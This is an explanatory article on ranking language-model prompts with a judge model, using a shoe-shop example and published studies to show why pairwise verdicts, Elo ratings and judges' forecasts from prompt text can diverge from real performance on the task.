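# Ranking language-model prompts with a judge model, and what the ranking shows about real performance

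## Prompts, judge models and what counts as performance

A prompt is the written instruction that tells a language model what to do and how. The same model can do a job well with one wording and badly with another, so people who build on these models usually write several prompts and choose among them. Since 2023, many have used a second language model to make the choice. That model compares the prompts two at a time, and a program turns the results into a ranking.

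Suppose the owner of an online shoe shop wants an assistant to answer customers' messages. Prompt A is two sentences long and tells the assistant to be brief and to quote the returns policy exactly. Prompt B is a page long and gives the assistant a name, a friendly manner and steps for calming an angry customer. The owner pastes both into a strong model and asks which is better. The model picks B and gives sensible-sounding reasons.

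The *task model* will answer the customers. The *judge model* is the one the owner consulted, and it may be the same model in another role. A *test input* is a customer message on which the owner tries the prompts. *Ground truth* for a test input is a result the owner has good reason to trust, such as the refund deadline in the shop's written policy or a careful verdict from someone on the support desk.

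### Downstream performance

The owner cares about how good the assistant's replies will be once it is running. For a prompt p, call this its downstream performance:

V(p) = E[u(x, y)]

Here x is an input from real use, y is the task model's response to x under prompt p, and u is a score for that response. E is the expected value, an average over the messages customers send. It also averages over the replies the task model might give to each message, since language models usually write with some randomness.

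V(p) depends on the task model and the mix of customers as well as the prompt. A different task model would produce different replies, and a different mix of customers can change which prompt is better. Suppose prompt A leads to a solved problem in 90% of messages about late parcels and 50% of messages about refunds, and prompt B does so in 85% and 80%. If refunds make up a fifth of the messages and late parcels the rest, B is better, with a V(p) of 0.84 against 0.82. If refunds make up only a tenth, A is better, with 0.86 against 0.845.

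The owner also has to decide what u measures. It could be correctness, scored 1 if the reply states the policy accurately and 0 if it does not. It could be human preference, meaning which reply customers like more. Or it could be an effect in use, such as whether the reply solved the customer's problem without a second message. A warm, detailed reply that gets the refund deadline wrong does well on preference and badly on correctness, and its effect in use may show up only a week later, when the shop rejects the parcel.

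Such disagreements turn up in measurements too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) scored several models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and on MT-Bench, their own set of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups, which GPT-4 graded out of ten. LLaMA-13B, which had no training in conversation, scored 47.0 on MMLU, while Vicuna-7B, a smaller model trained on about 3,000 good conversations, scored 37.3. The order reversed on MT-Bench, where LLaMA-13B scored 2.61 and Vicuna-7B scored 5.95. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a few thousand conversations can teach a model a style that GPT-4 prefers without improving its exam score much.

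This result reflects some difference in substance as well as style. When a user asked for three ways in which a central bank's bond purchases affect daily life, LLaMA-13B gave "increasing the money supply" three times, with small variations. The open-ended test revealed a real failing that a multiple-choice exam cannot. The two standards also often give similar results. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that rankings of models from pairwise comparisons agree strongly with rankings by accuracy, where correct answers exist to check against. Still, "which prompt is better?" has no answer until someone chooses u, and a judge model given only that question will make its own choice.

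### Two ways to use a judge

The shoe-shop owner used *prompt-text judging*. The judge reads the candidate prompts and predicts which will work better, and the task model never runs. A typical instruction would be:

> Below are two prompts for an assistant that answers customers of an online shoe shop. Which prompt will lead to better replies? Answer A, B or tie.

In *response judging*, the owner first runs both prompts on the same customer messages and then shows the judge the replies:

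> Below is a customer's message, followed by two replies. Which reply serves the customer better? Answer A, B or tie.

The default instruction that Zheng and colleagues wrote for GPT-4 is a longer version of this. It tells the judge to consider factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and depth, to give a short explanation before its verdict, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. They also tried having the judge score one answer at a time, which scales better because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates (ten prompts make 45 pairs). They expected that single scores might miss small differences and might shift more than pairwise verdicts when the judge model changes.

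The two designs may return the same letter, A or B, but they give the judge very different information about V(p). In prompt-text judging, the judge sees only p. It has to predict which messages customers will send and how the task model will reply, then apply its own standard to the predicted replies. The owner can help somewhat by adding sample messages or a description of the task model, but the judge still doesn't see the actual replies, y, and a prompt affects V(p) only through them.

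In response judging, the messages x and replies y are real, at least for the sample. The judge's verdict replaces u, the correctness, preference or effect that the owner had in mind. If u is "the problem was solved", the judge cannot observe it, because the solving happens after the reply. The sample can also be unrepresentative. Twenty messages from a quiet week may not resemble those from December, and one reply per message is only one of many that the task model could have written.

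Pairwise verdicts also lose the size of each difference. V(p) is an average of scores, so it depends on how much better one reply is than another, while a verdict of "A" records only which reply is better. If prompt B's replies are slightly friendlier than prompt A's on nine messages, but its tenth reply promises a refund the shop does not owe, B wins nine comparisons out of ten even though its average score may well be lower.

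### Reliability and validity

*Neither Valid nor Reliable* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) borrows two terms from measurement theory in the social sciences that help describe how a judge model can go wrong. Failures of *reliability* are random errors, which make a procedure give different results when someone repeats it. A judge model is reliable to the extent that it gives the same verdict when someone asks again or swaps the order of the candidates. Failures of *validity* are systematic errors, which push results away from the concept they are meant to capture. A judge model is valid to the extent that its verdict tracks what it is supposed to stand for.

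A judge's reliability can be tested without ground truth. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the same questions twice, then showed GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65.0% of cases. The test was hard because the two answers were often nearly indistinguishable, even to people. Judges have mostly become more consistent since. In *Ideation Arena* (2026), a study of research ideas written by language models, ten of eleven judges kept their verdict on overall quality in 70.6% to 92.5% of swapped comparisons. The eleventh, GPT-4o, did so in only 45.0%.

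Testing whether a judge model's verdicts are valid requires something to compare them with, and arithmetic is convenient because the right answer is not in dispute. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 ten maths questions, each with answers from two models, shown once in each order. In 14 of the 20 trials, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct. One question asked for the total price of five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. GPT-4 got $280 when it solved the problem on its own. When it judged answers of $115 and $295, it wrote out the three subtotals correctly, added them up to $295 and declared that answer right. Telling GPT-4 to solve each problem before judging cut the failures to 6 in 20, and including a solution it had produced independently in the judging prompt cut them to 3.

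A judge model can be reliable, giving consistent verdicts, without being valid, meaning that it measures what it is supposed to measure. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven judge models whether scientific claims went further than their evidence, then edited the claims. Some edits, such as new formatting or a different word order, should not have changed the verdict. Others, such as deleting a hedge, should have. Three human annotators confirmed which edits were which. With cut-offs set so that the judges were about equally consistent, they kept the same verdict on 94.5% of the edits that should not have changed it, but reacted to only 31.9% of the edits that should have, and to only 21.0% of deleted hedges.

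The same kind of edit occurs in customer service, though a judge model might do better there than on overclaiming in science, which is a narrow subject. Removing "usually" from "refunds usually arrive within five days" turns a claim about most refunds into a promise about all of them, and a judge that misses this difference will miss it consistently.

If an owner asks a judge ten times whether A or B is the better prompt and gets "B" every time, the answers are good evidence of what the judge will answer the eleventh time. They are very weak evidence about V(A) and V(B), since a mistaken belief about what makes a prompt work would produce the same ten answers.

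Most researchers use human verdicts as the standard for validity, but that choice is disputed. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, for example, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) take validity to mean agreement with human assessments, and a single annotator labelled all 534 items in their test. Chehbouni and colleagues object that the human verdicts may be poor measurements too. They compared how three papers that tested judge models on SummEval, a collection of summaries with human ratings, explained "fluency" to the judge. One gave no definition, one made up its own, and one used the original definition but mixed it up with a speech disorder. High agreement between a judge model and human raters is hard to interpret if they used different definitions.

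Of the kinds of validity that Chehbouni and colleagues list, *predictive validity* is the most useful for choosing prompts. A measurement has predictive validity if it predicts the observable things it should, so a ranking of prompts is valid in this sense if its top prompt then performs best in use.

### Where the method came from

Researchers had tried models as graders before mid-2023, but Zheng and colleagues made GPT-4 a standard judge. They wanted to evaluate chatbots on open-ended requests, where no answer key exists and human raters are slow and expensive. They used MT-Bench, a fixed set of questions in eight categories, from writing to maths, and Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and voted for the better answer. Chatbot Arena gathered about 30,000 votes in its first month.

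On MT-Bench, GPT-4 agreed with human experts in 85% of the comparisons where both picked a winner, while the experts agreed with one another in 81%. This result did much to spread the method. The figures drop to 66% and 63% when they include ties and cases where GPT-4's verdict changed after the answers swapped order. All these figures come from comparing answers from different models, so the 85% is not evidence that a judge can compare two prompts without seeing any replies.

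Tools for ranking prompts appeared almost at once. The developer Matt Shumer put the best known, gpt-prompt-engineer, online in July 2023. According to his documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms' *gpt-prompt-engineer* page, the user describes a task, such as writing headlines for a web page, and supplies some test cases, such as "Promoting an innovative new fitness app, Smartly". The program then has a model write candidate prompts. Each starts with a rating of 1200 on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and the ratings change as the prompts "compete against each other in generating responses to the test cases".

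So the tool generates responses before it ranks anything, and by Shumer's account it counts as response judging. Shumer does not name the model that picks the winners or print its instructions. A separate version for true-or-false classification needs no judge, because it compares each response with an expected output that the user supplies. Packt's *Automatic Prompt Engineering with Prompt-Royale* (2023) makes the same distinction, with Elo ratings for general tasks and ground truth for classification.

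Shumer's advice, "The higher the rating, the better the prompt", holds only if the test cases resemble real use and the judge's taste matches the user's. In March 2024 Shumer added a version for Claude 3 Opus that writes its own test cases from the task description. A model then supplies the inputs as well as the prompts, so the ratings are a little further removed from V(p). Nair, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) build on the same idea in *Tournament of Prompts*, where they evolve new prompts from old ones and set their Elo ratings through structured debates between models.

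According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company shut down gpt-4-0314, the GPT-4 version used for the worked examples in Zheng and colleagues' paper, on 26 March 2026. Nobody can now rerun those examples on that model through OpenAI's standard service. The page also lists 23 October as the scheduled shutdown date for its successor, gpt-4-0613.

Newer models now do the judging. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs GDPval-AA, a benchmark of office tasks that ranks models by Elo scores calculated from pairwise verdicts. An earlier version used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current version uses a panel of judges, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The five judges in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (November 2026) include Claude Opus,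 Claude Sonnet and the cheaper Claude Haiku.

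## How pairwise choices by a judge become a ranking of prompts

Verdicts are turned into a ranking in much the same way whichever model is the judge. Suppose the shoe-shop owner has ten candidate prompts and 50 real messages from customers. In response judging, the task model answers every message under every prompt, which makes 500 replies. For each of the 45 possible pairs of prompts, a program then shows the judge the two replies to each message. In *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer*, Wu, Verma and colleagues (2025) write f_p(x) for the task model's reply to input x under prompt p. They estimate μ(p, q), the probability that prompt p beats prompt q, as the share of inputs on which the judge prefers f_p(x) to f_q(x).

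Many judges favor whichever reply comes first, so the program asks about each pair of replies twice, with the order swapped. Zheng and colleagues count a win only when the same reply wins both times, and record a tie if the verdict reverses. They also describe a method that needs half as many calls, in which the program asks once with the replies in random order, expecting the bias to even out over many comparisons. Asking twice about 45 pairs on 50 messages takes 4,500 judge calls. Wu and colleagues' program makes fewer calls by focusing on the strongest prompts and the opponents that might still beat them.

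In prompt-text judging, the only way to get 50 verdicts on a pair is to ask the judge model essentially the same question 50 times. The same formulas can turn these verdicts into a ranking, but the verdicts differ only because the model's output is partly random or because someone reworded the question, whereas in response judging they also differ because customers' messages differ.

### Choosing between two replies or scoring each alone

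The owner could have the judge score each reply out of ten instead of comparing pairs, then average the scores for each prompt. That takes 500 calls instead of 4,500, and it keeps some information about how much better one reply is than another. Wu and colleagues still prefer pairs, arguing that models' scores are often poorly calibrated.

A judge can choose between two responses or score each one separately, and the evidence suggests that the more accurate method depends on the judge. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested both methods on pairs of responses for which people had already marked the better one. At its best settings on one collection, GPT-4o was right 90.5% of the time when choosing and 88.0% when scoring. Smaller judges often did better with scoring. On MT-Bench, Prometheus-2-7B reached 81.6% by scoring and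 no more than 75.4% by choosing.

A forced choice can also make a small difference look like a large one. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the average gap between two sets of responses was 0.19 points out of ten when GPT-4o-mini scored them and 0.36 when GPT-4.1-mini did, and neither gap was statistically significant. Both judges still picked winners when they compared the same responses in pairs, but they often picked a different one when asked again. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested judges on weaker responses that included superficial features the judge favors. Pairwise preferences flipped in about 35% of cases, compared with 9% for separate scores.

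Scores and pairwise choices also contradict each other fairly often. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found a conflict in 23.32% of pairs. That count includes pairs where the judge gave equal scores but still picked a winner, and equal scores are common on a five-point scale. So some of the conflict comes from the coarse scale rather than from inconsistent judgments. A prompt owner with a strong judge has some reason to use pairs, but should be cautious about treating a win as a large difference.

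### Win rates, Copeland scores and ratings

The simplest summary of the verdicts is the win rate, which is a prompt's wins plus half its ties, divided by its comparisons. The *Copeland score*, which comes from the theory of voting, counts beaten opponents instead:

C(p) = the number of other prompts q for which μ(p, q) > 1/2

A prompt's Copeland score is the number of other prompts it beats, so a 26–24 win and a 50–0 win each add one. A prompt that beats every other prompt is the Condorcet winner, a term from voting theory. Wu and colleagues pick the Condorcet winner when there is one, and otherwise the prompt with the highest Copeland score.

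The *Elo rating* gives each prompt a number R and updates it after every comparison. Before prompts A and B meet, the formula gives A an expected score of

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

and afterwards A's new rating is

R_A + K(S_A − E_A)

where S_A is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. K sets how far one result can move a rating. Two prompts that both start at 1200 each have an expected score of 0.5. With K = 32, the winner of their first comparison moves to 1200 + 32 × (1 − 0.5) = 1216, and the loser drops to 1184.

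The gap between two ratings translates into an expected win rate, so *(Towards) Scalable Reliable Automated Evaluation with Large Language Models* (2026) recommends reporting the gaps along with the ranking. A lead of 100 points means an expected win rate of about 64%, and a lead of 200 means about 76%. Conversely, a win rate w corresponds to a gap of 400 × log10(w/(1 − w)), so a 70% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 147 points.

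Elo's step-by-step updates suit chess players, who improve and decline, because recent games count for more. A prompt is a fixed piece of text, so there is no good reason for the last comparison to matter more than the first. Chatbot Arena faced the same problem with chatbots. According to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the website's operators found that Elo ratings varied considerably. They first averaged the ratings over 1,000 random orderings of the votes, then switched to the *Bradley–Terry model*. This model gives each competitor a strength s, and the probability that A beats B is

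s_A / (s_A + s_B)

A program looks for the strengths that make the whole set of results most probable. It uses all the results at once, so their order has no effect. Setting R = 400 × log10(s) converts each strength s into a rating R on the Elo scale, with the same formula for the expected score. On Chatbot Arena's votes, Elo and Bradley–Terry gave almost the same ranking, but Bradley–Terry gave better estimates of the uncertainty. LMSYS also cautioned that a company can change a hosted model without notice. This applies to prompt rankings too, because the task model may change even if the shop's prompt stays the same.

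### Three prompts that beat one another

An invented example shows how much the choice of formula can matter. The owner compares three prompts, A, B and C, with 50 comparisons for each pair and no ties. A beats B 30–20, B beats C 28–22, and C beats A 27–23.

| Prompt | Wins out of 100 | Win rate | Copeland score | Bradley–Terry rating (average 1200) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 + 23 | 53% | 1 | 1214 |
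| B | 20 + 28 | 48% | 1 | 1191 |
| C | 22 + 27 | 49% | 1 | 1195 |

All three prompts tie by Copeland score because each beat one opponent: A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. Win rate and Bradley–Terry both rank A first and C second, even though each lost to the prompt ranked just below it. The Bradley–Terry ratings imply that A should win about 53% of its comparisons with C, but it won 46%. No set of ratings can reproduce this cycle, because ratings put the prompts in a single order.

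An Elo program could return almost any ranking, depending on the order in which it processes the comparisons. For example, it might use only the 50 comparisons between A and B, with both prompts starting at 1200 and K = 32. If A's 30 wins come before its 20 losses, B finishes about 240 points ahead, despite having lost 30–20. If the losses come first, A finishes about 350 points ahead. A 60% win rate should correspond to a gap of 70 points. These orders are extreme, but a program that processes all the refund messages before all the late-parcel messages could easily produce long streaks.

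Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Elo Uncovered*, measured the effect with simulated contests of 1,000 games. The ratings were stable when one side won at least 60% of the time. When the win rate was near 50%, a single ordering of the games often ranked the weaker side first, especially with a large K, and the ratings became stable only after averaging over at least 100 shuffles. Some current rankings average over many more, such as *Auto-Research Arena* (2026), which uses 4,000 shuffles and K = 32.

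Shuffling removes the effect of order but adds no evidence, and the owner's three results contain very little. A judge that tossed a coin for each choice would produce a split of 30–20 or wider in about 20% of sets of 50, 28–22 or wider in about 48%, and 27–23 or wider in about 67%. A prompt needs to win at least 33–17 to pass the usual 5% threshold. The cycle isn't strong evidence either, since three coin-tossed contests form a cycle a quarter of the time. The owner cannot yet tell which of the three prompts the judge prefers.

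### When the judge's preferences really do run in a circle

A cycle may remain even after more comparisons. This is called *non-transitivity*: the judge prefers A to B and B to C, but not A to C. Downstream performance, V(p), cannot be non-transitive because it gives each prompt a single number, so if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A also scores higher than C.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in comparisons between chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged 20 models' answers to AlpacaEval, a varied set of user requests. Each judge compared each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. The researchers averaged the probabilities the judge gave each answer, and counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie. For selected groups of three models, they counted the requests on which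 no ranking fitted all three preferences. This included cases where A tied with B and B tied with C, but A beat C.

With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 3.98% of requests failed this test when the three models were far apart in quality, and 8.45% failed when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, between 20% and 23% failed in every group. Prompts for the same task model may well resemble the close group, since the same model writes all the replies.

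Most of these failures involved near-ties. When Xu and colleagues removed the band for ties, the rates fell to between 0.25% and 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo, and to below 2% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. The low rate for GPT-3.5-Turbo doesn't make it a good judge, because the order of the answers affected its preferences on more than 96% of requests. A judge that always chooses the longer reply would never produce a cycle, and Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases of this kind kept GPT-3.5-Turbo's remaining preferences consistent.

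In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues also trace most inconsistencies to ties. Like Zheng and colleagues, they counted a reversed verdict as a tie. They found an inconsistency in 15.22% of the small groups of answers that Llama-3.1-70B judged. Some of these inconsistencies may be harmless. If A is slightly better than B and B slightly better than C, the judge may miss both differences and call those pairs ties, yet detect the larger difference between A and C.

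Newer judges are not always more consistent. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which covers long answers to questions, found full cycles at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Reasoning before the verdict does not reliably help either. In Xu and colleagues' test on three closely matched models, it made GPT-4-Turbo less sensitive to the order of the answers but raised the number of requests it judged inconsistently from 68 to 153.

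Cycles on single requests mostly disappear when preferences are averaged over all requests. GPT-4-Turbo's averaged preferences among the 20 models contained no full cycle. Smaller inconsistencies remained, and they affected the common shortcut of ranking everything by its win rate against a single fixed opponent. When Xu and colleagues tried each of the 20 models as the opponent, only 20% of the models kept the same rank every time. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley–Terry strengths produced a ranking slightly closer to the one from Chatbot Arena's human votes, with a rank correlation of 96.4% instead of 95.0% after a correction for length. An owner who compares each new prompt only with the one now in use is taking the same shortcut.

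*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) shows that cycles can arise from pooling several orderings, each of which is consistent on its own. Suppose a third of the judge's verdicts are based on brevity, a third on warmth and a third on accuracy. If brevity ranks the prompts A, B, C, warmth ranks them B, C, A, and accuracy ranks them C, A, B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one.

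Different kinds of message can also produce a cycle, even if the judge scores every reply perfectly. Say prompt A's replies deserve 3 points on messages about parcels, 1 on refunds and 2 on sizes, while B's deserve 2, 3 and 1, and C's deserve 1, 2 and 3. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each on two of the three subjects, yet all three prompts average 2 points. The cycle appears because pairwise verdicts record which reply won but not by how much.

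Using a more sophisticated formula to repair cycles seems to improve rankings little. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (Gupta and Kumar, 2026), four judge models compared eight summaries of each of 30 articles for coherence. Only 0.8% to 4.1% of groups of three summaries formed cycles, but each article had 56 such groups, and a third to a half of the articles had at least one cycle. Win rates, Bradley–Terry strengths and Copeland scores produced rankings that agreed equally well with human ratings. The choice of judge made far more difference than the formula. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation, agreement was 0.714 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.071 with Mistral-Small.

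### An Elo tournament of prompts

DEEVO, a program by Nair and colleagues, uses Elo ratings to search automatically for better prompts. It starts with ten prompts, each rated 1000, and pairs them at random. For each pair it draws one test input, and the task model answers it once with each prompt. Two models then debate the answers, each defending one, with opening statements and three rounds of rebuttal. A final model call picks the winner, and the Elo formula updates both ratings.

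The debaters receive the task and the two responses, but not the prompts. So DEEVO uses response judging, even though its ratings belong to prompts. Another model then reads the two prompts and the debate, and combines the prompts' strengths into a new prompt, which also starts with a rating of 1000. The program sometimes edits the new prompt further. It reserves some places in the next generation for new prompts and fills the rest with the highest-rated prompts.

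DEEVO worked well on ABCD, a set of customer-service conversations from clothing retail with known correct actions. The prompt it chose reached 83.7% accuracy, compared with 68.5% for the model without an optimized prompt and 77.3% for SPO, a rival search that also works without known answers. When Nair and colleagues replaced the debate with a single judge call, accuracy fell to 74.1%. On a set of navigation puzzles, DEEVO and SPO scored almost the same, at 97.0 and 97.2 on a combined measure of precision and recall.

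These results are good evidence that the whole procedure can find better prompts, but weaker evidence that a prompt's rating tracks its accuracy. Nair and colleagues report correlations of 0.137 and 0.156 between the final prompts' accuracy and their average and maximum Elo ratings. Both are statistically significant, but either rating accounts for only about 2% of the variation in accuracy. On the puzzles, the top prompt's test score rose with its rating, though over only five generations.

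Ratings in the ABCD experiment would tend to rise even if a coin toss decided every debate. After the first round, the winners would be above 1000 and the losers below it, and the program would keep the winners. Nair and colleagues also take the rise as a sign that the prompts were improving, but it could happen without any improvement. A prompt takes part in about one debate per generation, each on a single input, so its rating after five generations is based on about five results.

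### What a rating measures

The starting number on an Elo scale is arbitrary. Nair and colleagues use 1000, gpt-prompt-engineer uses 1200 and *Auto-Research Arena* uses 1500. Adding 300 points to every prompt's rating in a tournament would not change any prediction, because predictions depend only on the gaps between ratings, which summarize the judge's choices.

To see how little a gap says about accuracy, imagine a judge that never makes a mistake. It picks the correct reply when only one is correct, and declares a tie when both are right or both are wrong. If a and b are the shares of messages that prompts A and B get right, A's win rate is

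1/2 + (a − b)/2

With this judge, a 70% win rate, or a lead of 147 points, means that A is right on 40 percentage points more of the messages than B. The owner still can't tell whether A is right 90% of the time and B 50%, or A 50% and B 10%. If the judge prefers warmer replies instead, A could lead by 147 points even though both prompts are equally accurate. If the judge compares the text of the prompts, the same lead means that it named A as the better prompt in 70% of its answers, before the task model had replied to any customers.

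## Why a judge's forecast is not a measurement of responses

A ranking built from the text of prompts alone may still put them in the right order. The trouble is that nothing in the procedure would reveal a wrong order. The argument has five steps:

1. Downstream performance, V(p), is a fact about the task model's responses.
2. A judge that reads only the prompts observes none of those responses.
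3. Its verdict therefore depends only on the text of the prompts and on what the judge already believes, meaning whatever its training has led it to expect of such prompts.
4. Asking again gives a more precise estimate of that belief and leaves any error in it untouched.
5. So a ranking made this way cannot by itself show which prompt performs better.

This argument holds even if judge models forecast well, and it also applies to a human expert who reads two prompts without running them.

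People use the word "score" for three different things. A *forecast* is a claim that a person or model makes about responses without having seen any of them. A *measurement* rates the task model's responses on the quality the owner cares about. A *proxy score* also rates the task model's responses, but on a stand-in for that quality. If the shoe-shop owner cares about correct answers, the judge's choice between two prompts is a forecast, its choice between two replies is a proxy score, and a count of replies that match the written policy is a measurement.

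A proxy score can predict real performance very well. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) ranked models on reasoning tasks using the probabilities each model assigned to the text of an expert's solution. The best of these proxies had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the models' true performance, compared with 0.36 for cross-entropy loss, a more familiar proxy that reflects how badly a model predicts text. Both proxies sound reasonable, so a comparison with real results was needed to show which one to trust.

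### A precise ranking that is wrong

Suppose the shop's owner has two new prompts. Prompt A is well organized and tells the assistant to reassure the customer before dealing with the request. Prompt B is plainer and tells it to check the returns policy first. The owner asks a judge which prompt will produce more correct answers, 500 times with A listed first and 500 times with B listed first. The judge names A in 80% of the 1,000 calls.

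The owner then runs both prompts on 2,000 past questions whose right answers the support desk has already settled. The task model is right 62% of the time under A and 70% under B. Perhaps under A it tends to reassure the customer and then grant refunds that the policy rules out, which would be hard to foresee from reading the prompt.

| Result | What it estimates | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge names A in 80% of 1,000 calls | How often this judge names A when someone asks in this way | 77.5% to 82.5% |
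| 62% of 2,000 answers correct under A | The task model's accuracy under A on questions like these | 59.9% to 64.1% |
| 70% of 2,000 answers correct under B | The task model's accuracy under B on questions like these | 68.0% to 72.0% |

The first row doesn't contradict the other two, because it describes the judge and they describe the task model. With 10,000 calls, the judge's interval would shrink to between 79.2% and 80.8%, and the owner would be no closer to discovering that B is ahead by eight points. (The interval for that lead runs from about 5 to 11 points, treating the two sets of answers as independent.)

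If prompt A wins 80% of its comparisons with prompt B, it leads by 241 points on the Elo scale. This lead depends partly on the judge's temperature, a setting that controls how random its output is. Changing the temperature can therefore change the lead even when the prompts and the task model stay the same. If the judge replies with a single letter and no reasoning, halving the temperature squares the odds that it picks A, from 4:1 to 16:1. A then wins 94% of comparisons and leads by 482 points. Doubling the temperature instead cuts the odds to 2:1 and the lead to 120 points.

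The 80% also doesn't mean that A has an 80% chance of being the better prompt. To read it that way, the owner would need to know that, across many pairs of prompts on which the judge split 80–20, the favored prompt turned out better about 80% of the time. All 1,000 calls concern a single pair, so they would count as only one case.

A judge model can score responses consistently and still be wrong. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) tested two small models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, by having each score 300 responses three times on a 100-point scale. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their scores correlated with the average ratings of nine people at only 0.275 and 0.340. LLaMA-3-8B, the more consistent of the two, scored responses 23 points too high on average.

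The nine people's ratings agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.967, so noise in those ratings explains little of the gap. These judge models are small and old, and a strong current model would probably do better. They were also given the responses, which a model judging only prompt text does not have.

### What a judge can know without seeing replies

An owner might object to step 1 because a judge can spot some of a prompt's strengths and flaws by reading it. For example, a page-long prompt usually costs more to run than a two-sentence one, and a prompt might contain a customer's home address or state the wrong refund deadline.

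Cost and privacy matter, but they are not part of V(p). The wrong deadline does affect V(p), and the judge's forecast about it is likely to be right because models usually repeat the facts in their instructions. But people know this only from seeing how models reply. Any prediction of performance from a prompt's text needs such knowledge, which is much less certain for differences such as the order of the instructions or the number of examples.

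One objection to steps 2 and 3 is that, if the judge is also the task model, it might have some information about how it tends to respond. Its forecast of which of two prompts it will handle better could then draw on that information.

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested this kind of self-knowledge on twelve models and nine sets of tests, covering behavior such as abandoning a correct answer when a user pushes back. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a given way in various situations, and the researchers compared the predictions with measured rates. The average correlation was 0.04 when the models had only a description of each situation and 0.24 when they had the exact test questions.

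Asking the same question about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28. Other models' predictions about themselves matched the target model's behavior better (0.35) than its own predictions did. The best predictor, at 0.53, was the average of the other models' measured behavior. Recent large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at describing themselves. The owner would probably learn more from seeing how the two prompts worked on another model than from asking the task model about itself.

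Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, studied a task closer to choosing between prompts. They asked models whether an edit to a prompt would change their own answer, then ran both versions. On one school maths problem, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading statement would not change their answer, but it changed the answer from 623 to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

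The best of 18 models scored 0.147 across nine kinds of question about its own behavior, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the score of a simple rule that ignores the particular example. So models can partly predict the effect of a prompt, but not nearly well enough to replace a test.

Researchers still disagree about whether models have any inside knowledge of themselves. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped predict its behavior more than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models were not consistently better at predicting whether their own answers would be correct than at predicting whether another model's would be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar dispute. One group found that models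 trained to predict their own behavior did so better than other models trained on the same task. Another group replied that models predict any similar model well, and that each model is most similar to itself.

The positive results mostly concern single answers, whereas V(p) is an average over many. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that this difference matters because a model's tendency across many situations is not present in any one of its computations. But step 3 would still hold even if the judge had excellent self-knowledge. Self-knowledge would make the forecast more accurate, but the forecast would still be based on what the judge already believes rather than on observed responses. The owner would need to run the prompts to find out how accurate it was.

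### Why more votes don't help much

Averaging many guesses often works well because the errors partly cancel. When a crowd guesses the weight of an ox, for example, some people guess too high and others too low. The prompts' owner might hope that averaging 1,000 judge calls will cancel errors in the same way.

Errors cancel only if they differ. Suppose the owner asks the judge to predict A's lead over B in percentage points. If the judge's answers are off by b on average and vary around that average with standard deviation σ, the expected squared error of the mean of n independent answers is

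b² + σ²/n

More calls to the judge shrink only the second term. Suppose the judge predicts on average that A will lead by 5 points, with a standard deviation of 6, but A actually trails by 8, so b is 13. A single answer then has a typical error of 14.3 points, and the average of 1,000 answers has a typical error of 13.0.

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured how similar a judge's repeated errors are on LLMBar, a collection of paired responses designed to mislead judges. Errors in votes sampled from the same Qwen3 model had a correlation of 0.944 to 0.972. The smallest Qwen3 judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with a majority of three and 48.2% with a majority of five. By the standard formula for correlated data, 1,000 votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to about 1.05 independent votes.

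Repeated votes from the MiniMax models in the same study had a lower correlation, around 0.7, but 1,000 of them are still equivalent to only about 1.4 independent votes. Using different judges should help more, since they may not make the same mistakes. However, panels that mixed models from different companies also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. Modern judges were trained on much of the same text, including the same advice on writing prompts. If that advice is out of date for the task model, every judge on a panel may be wrong.

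### Forecasters who keep score

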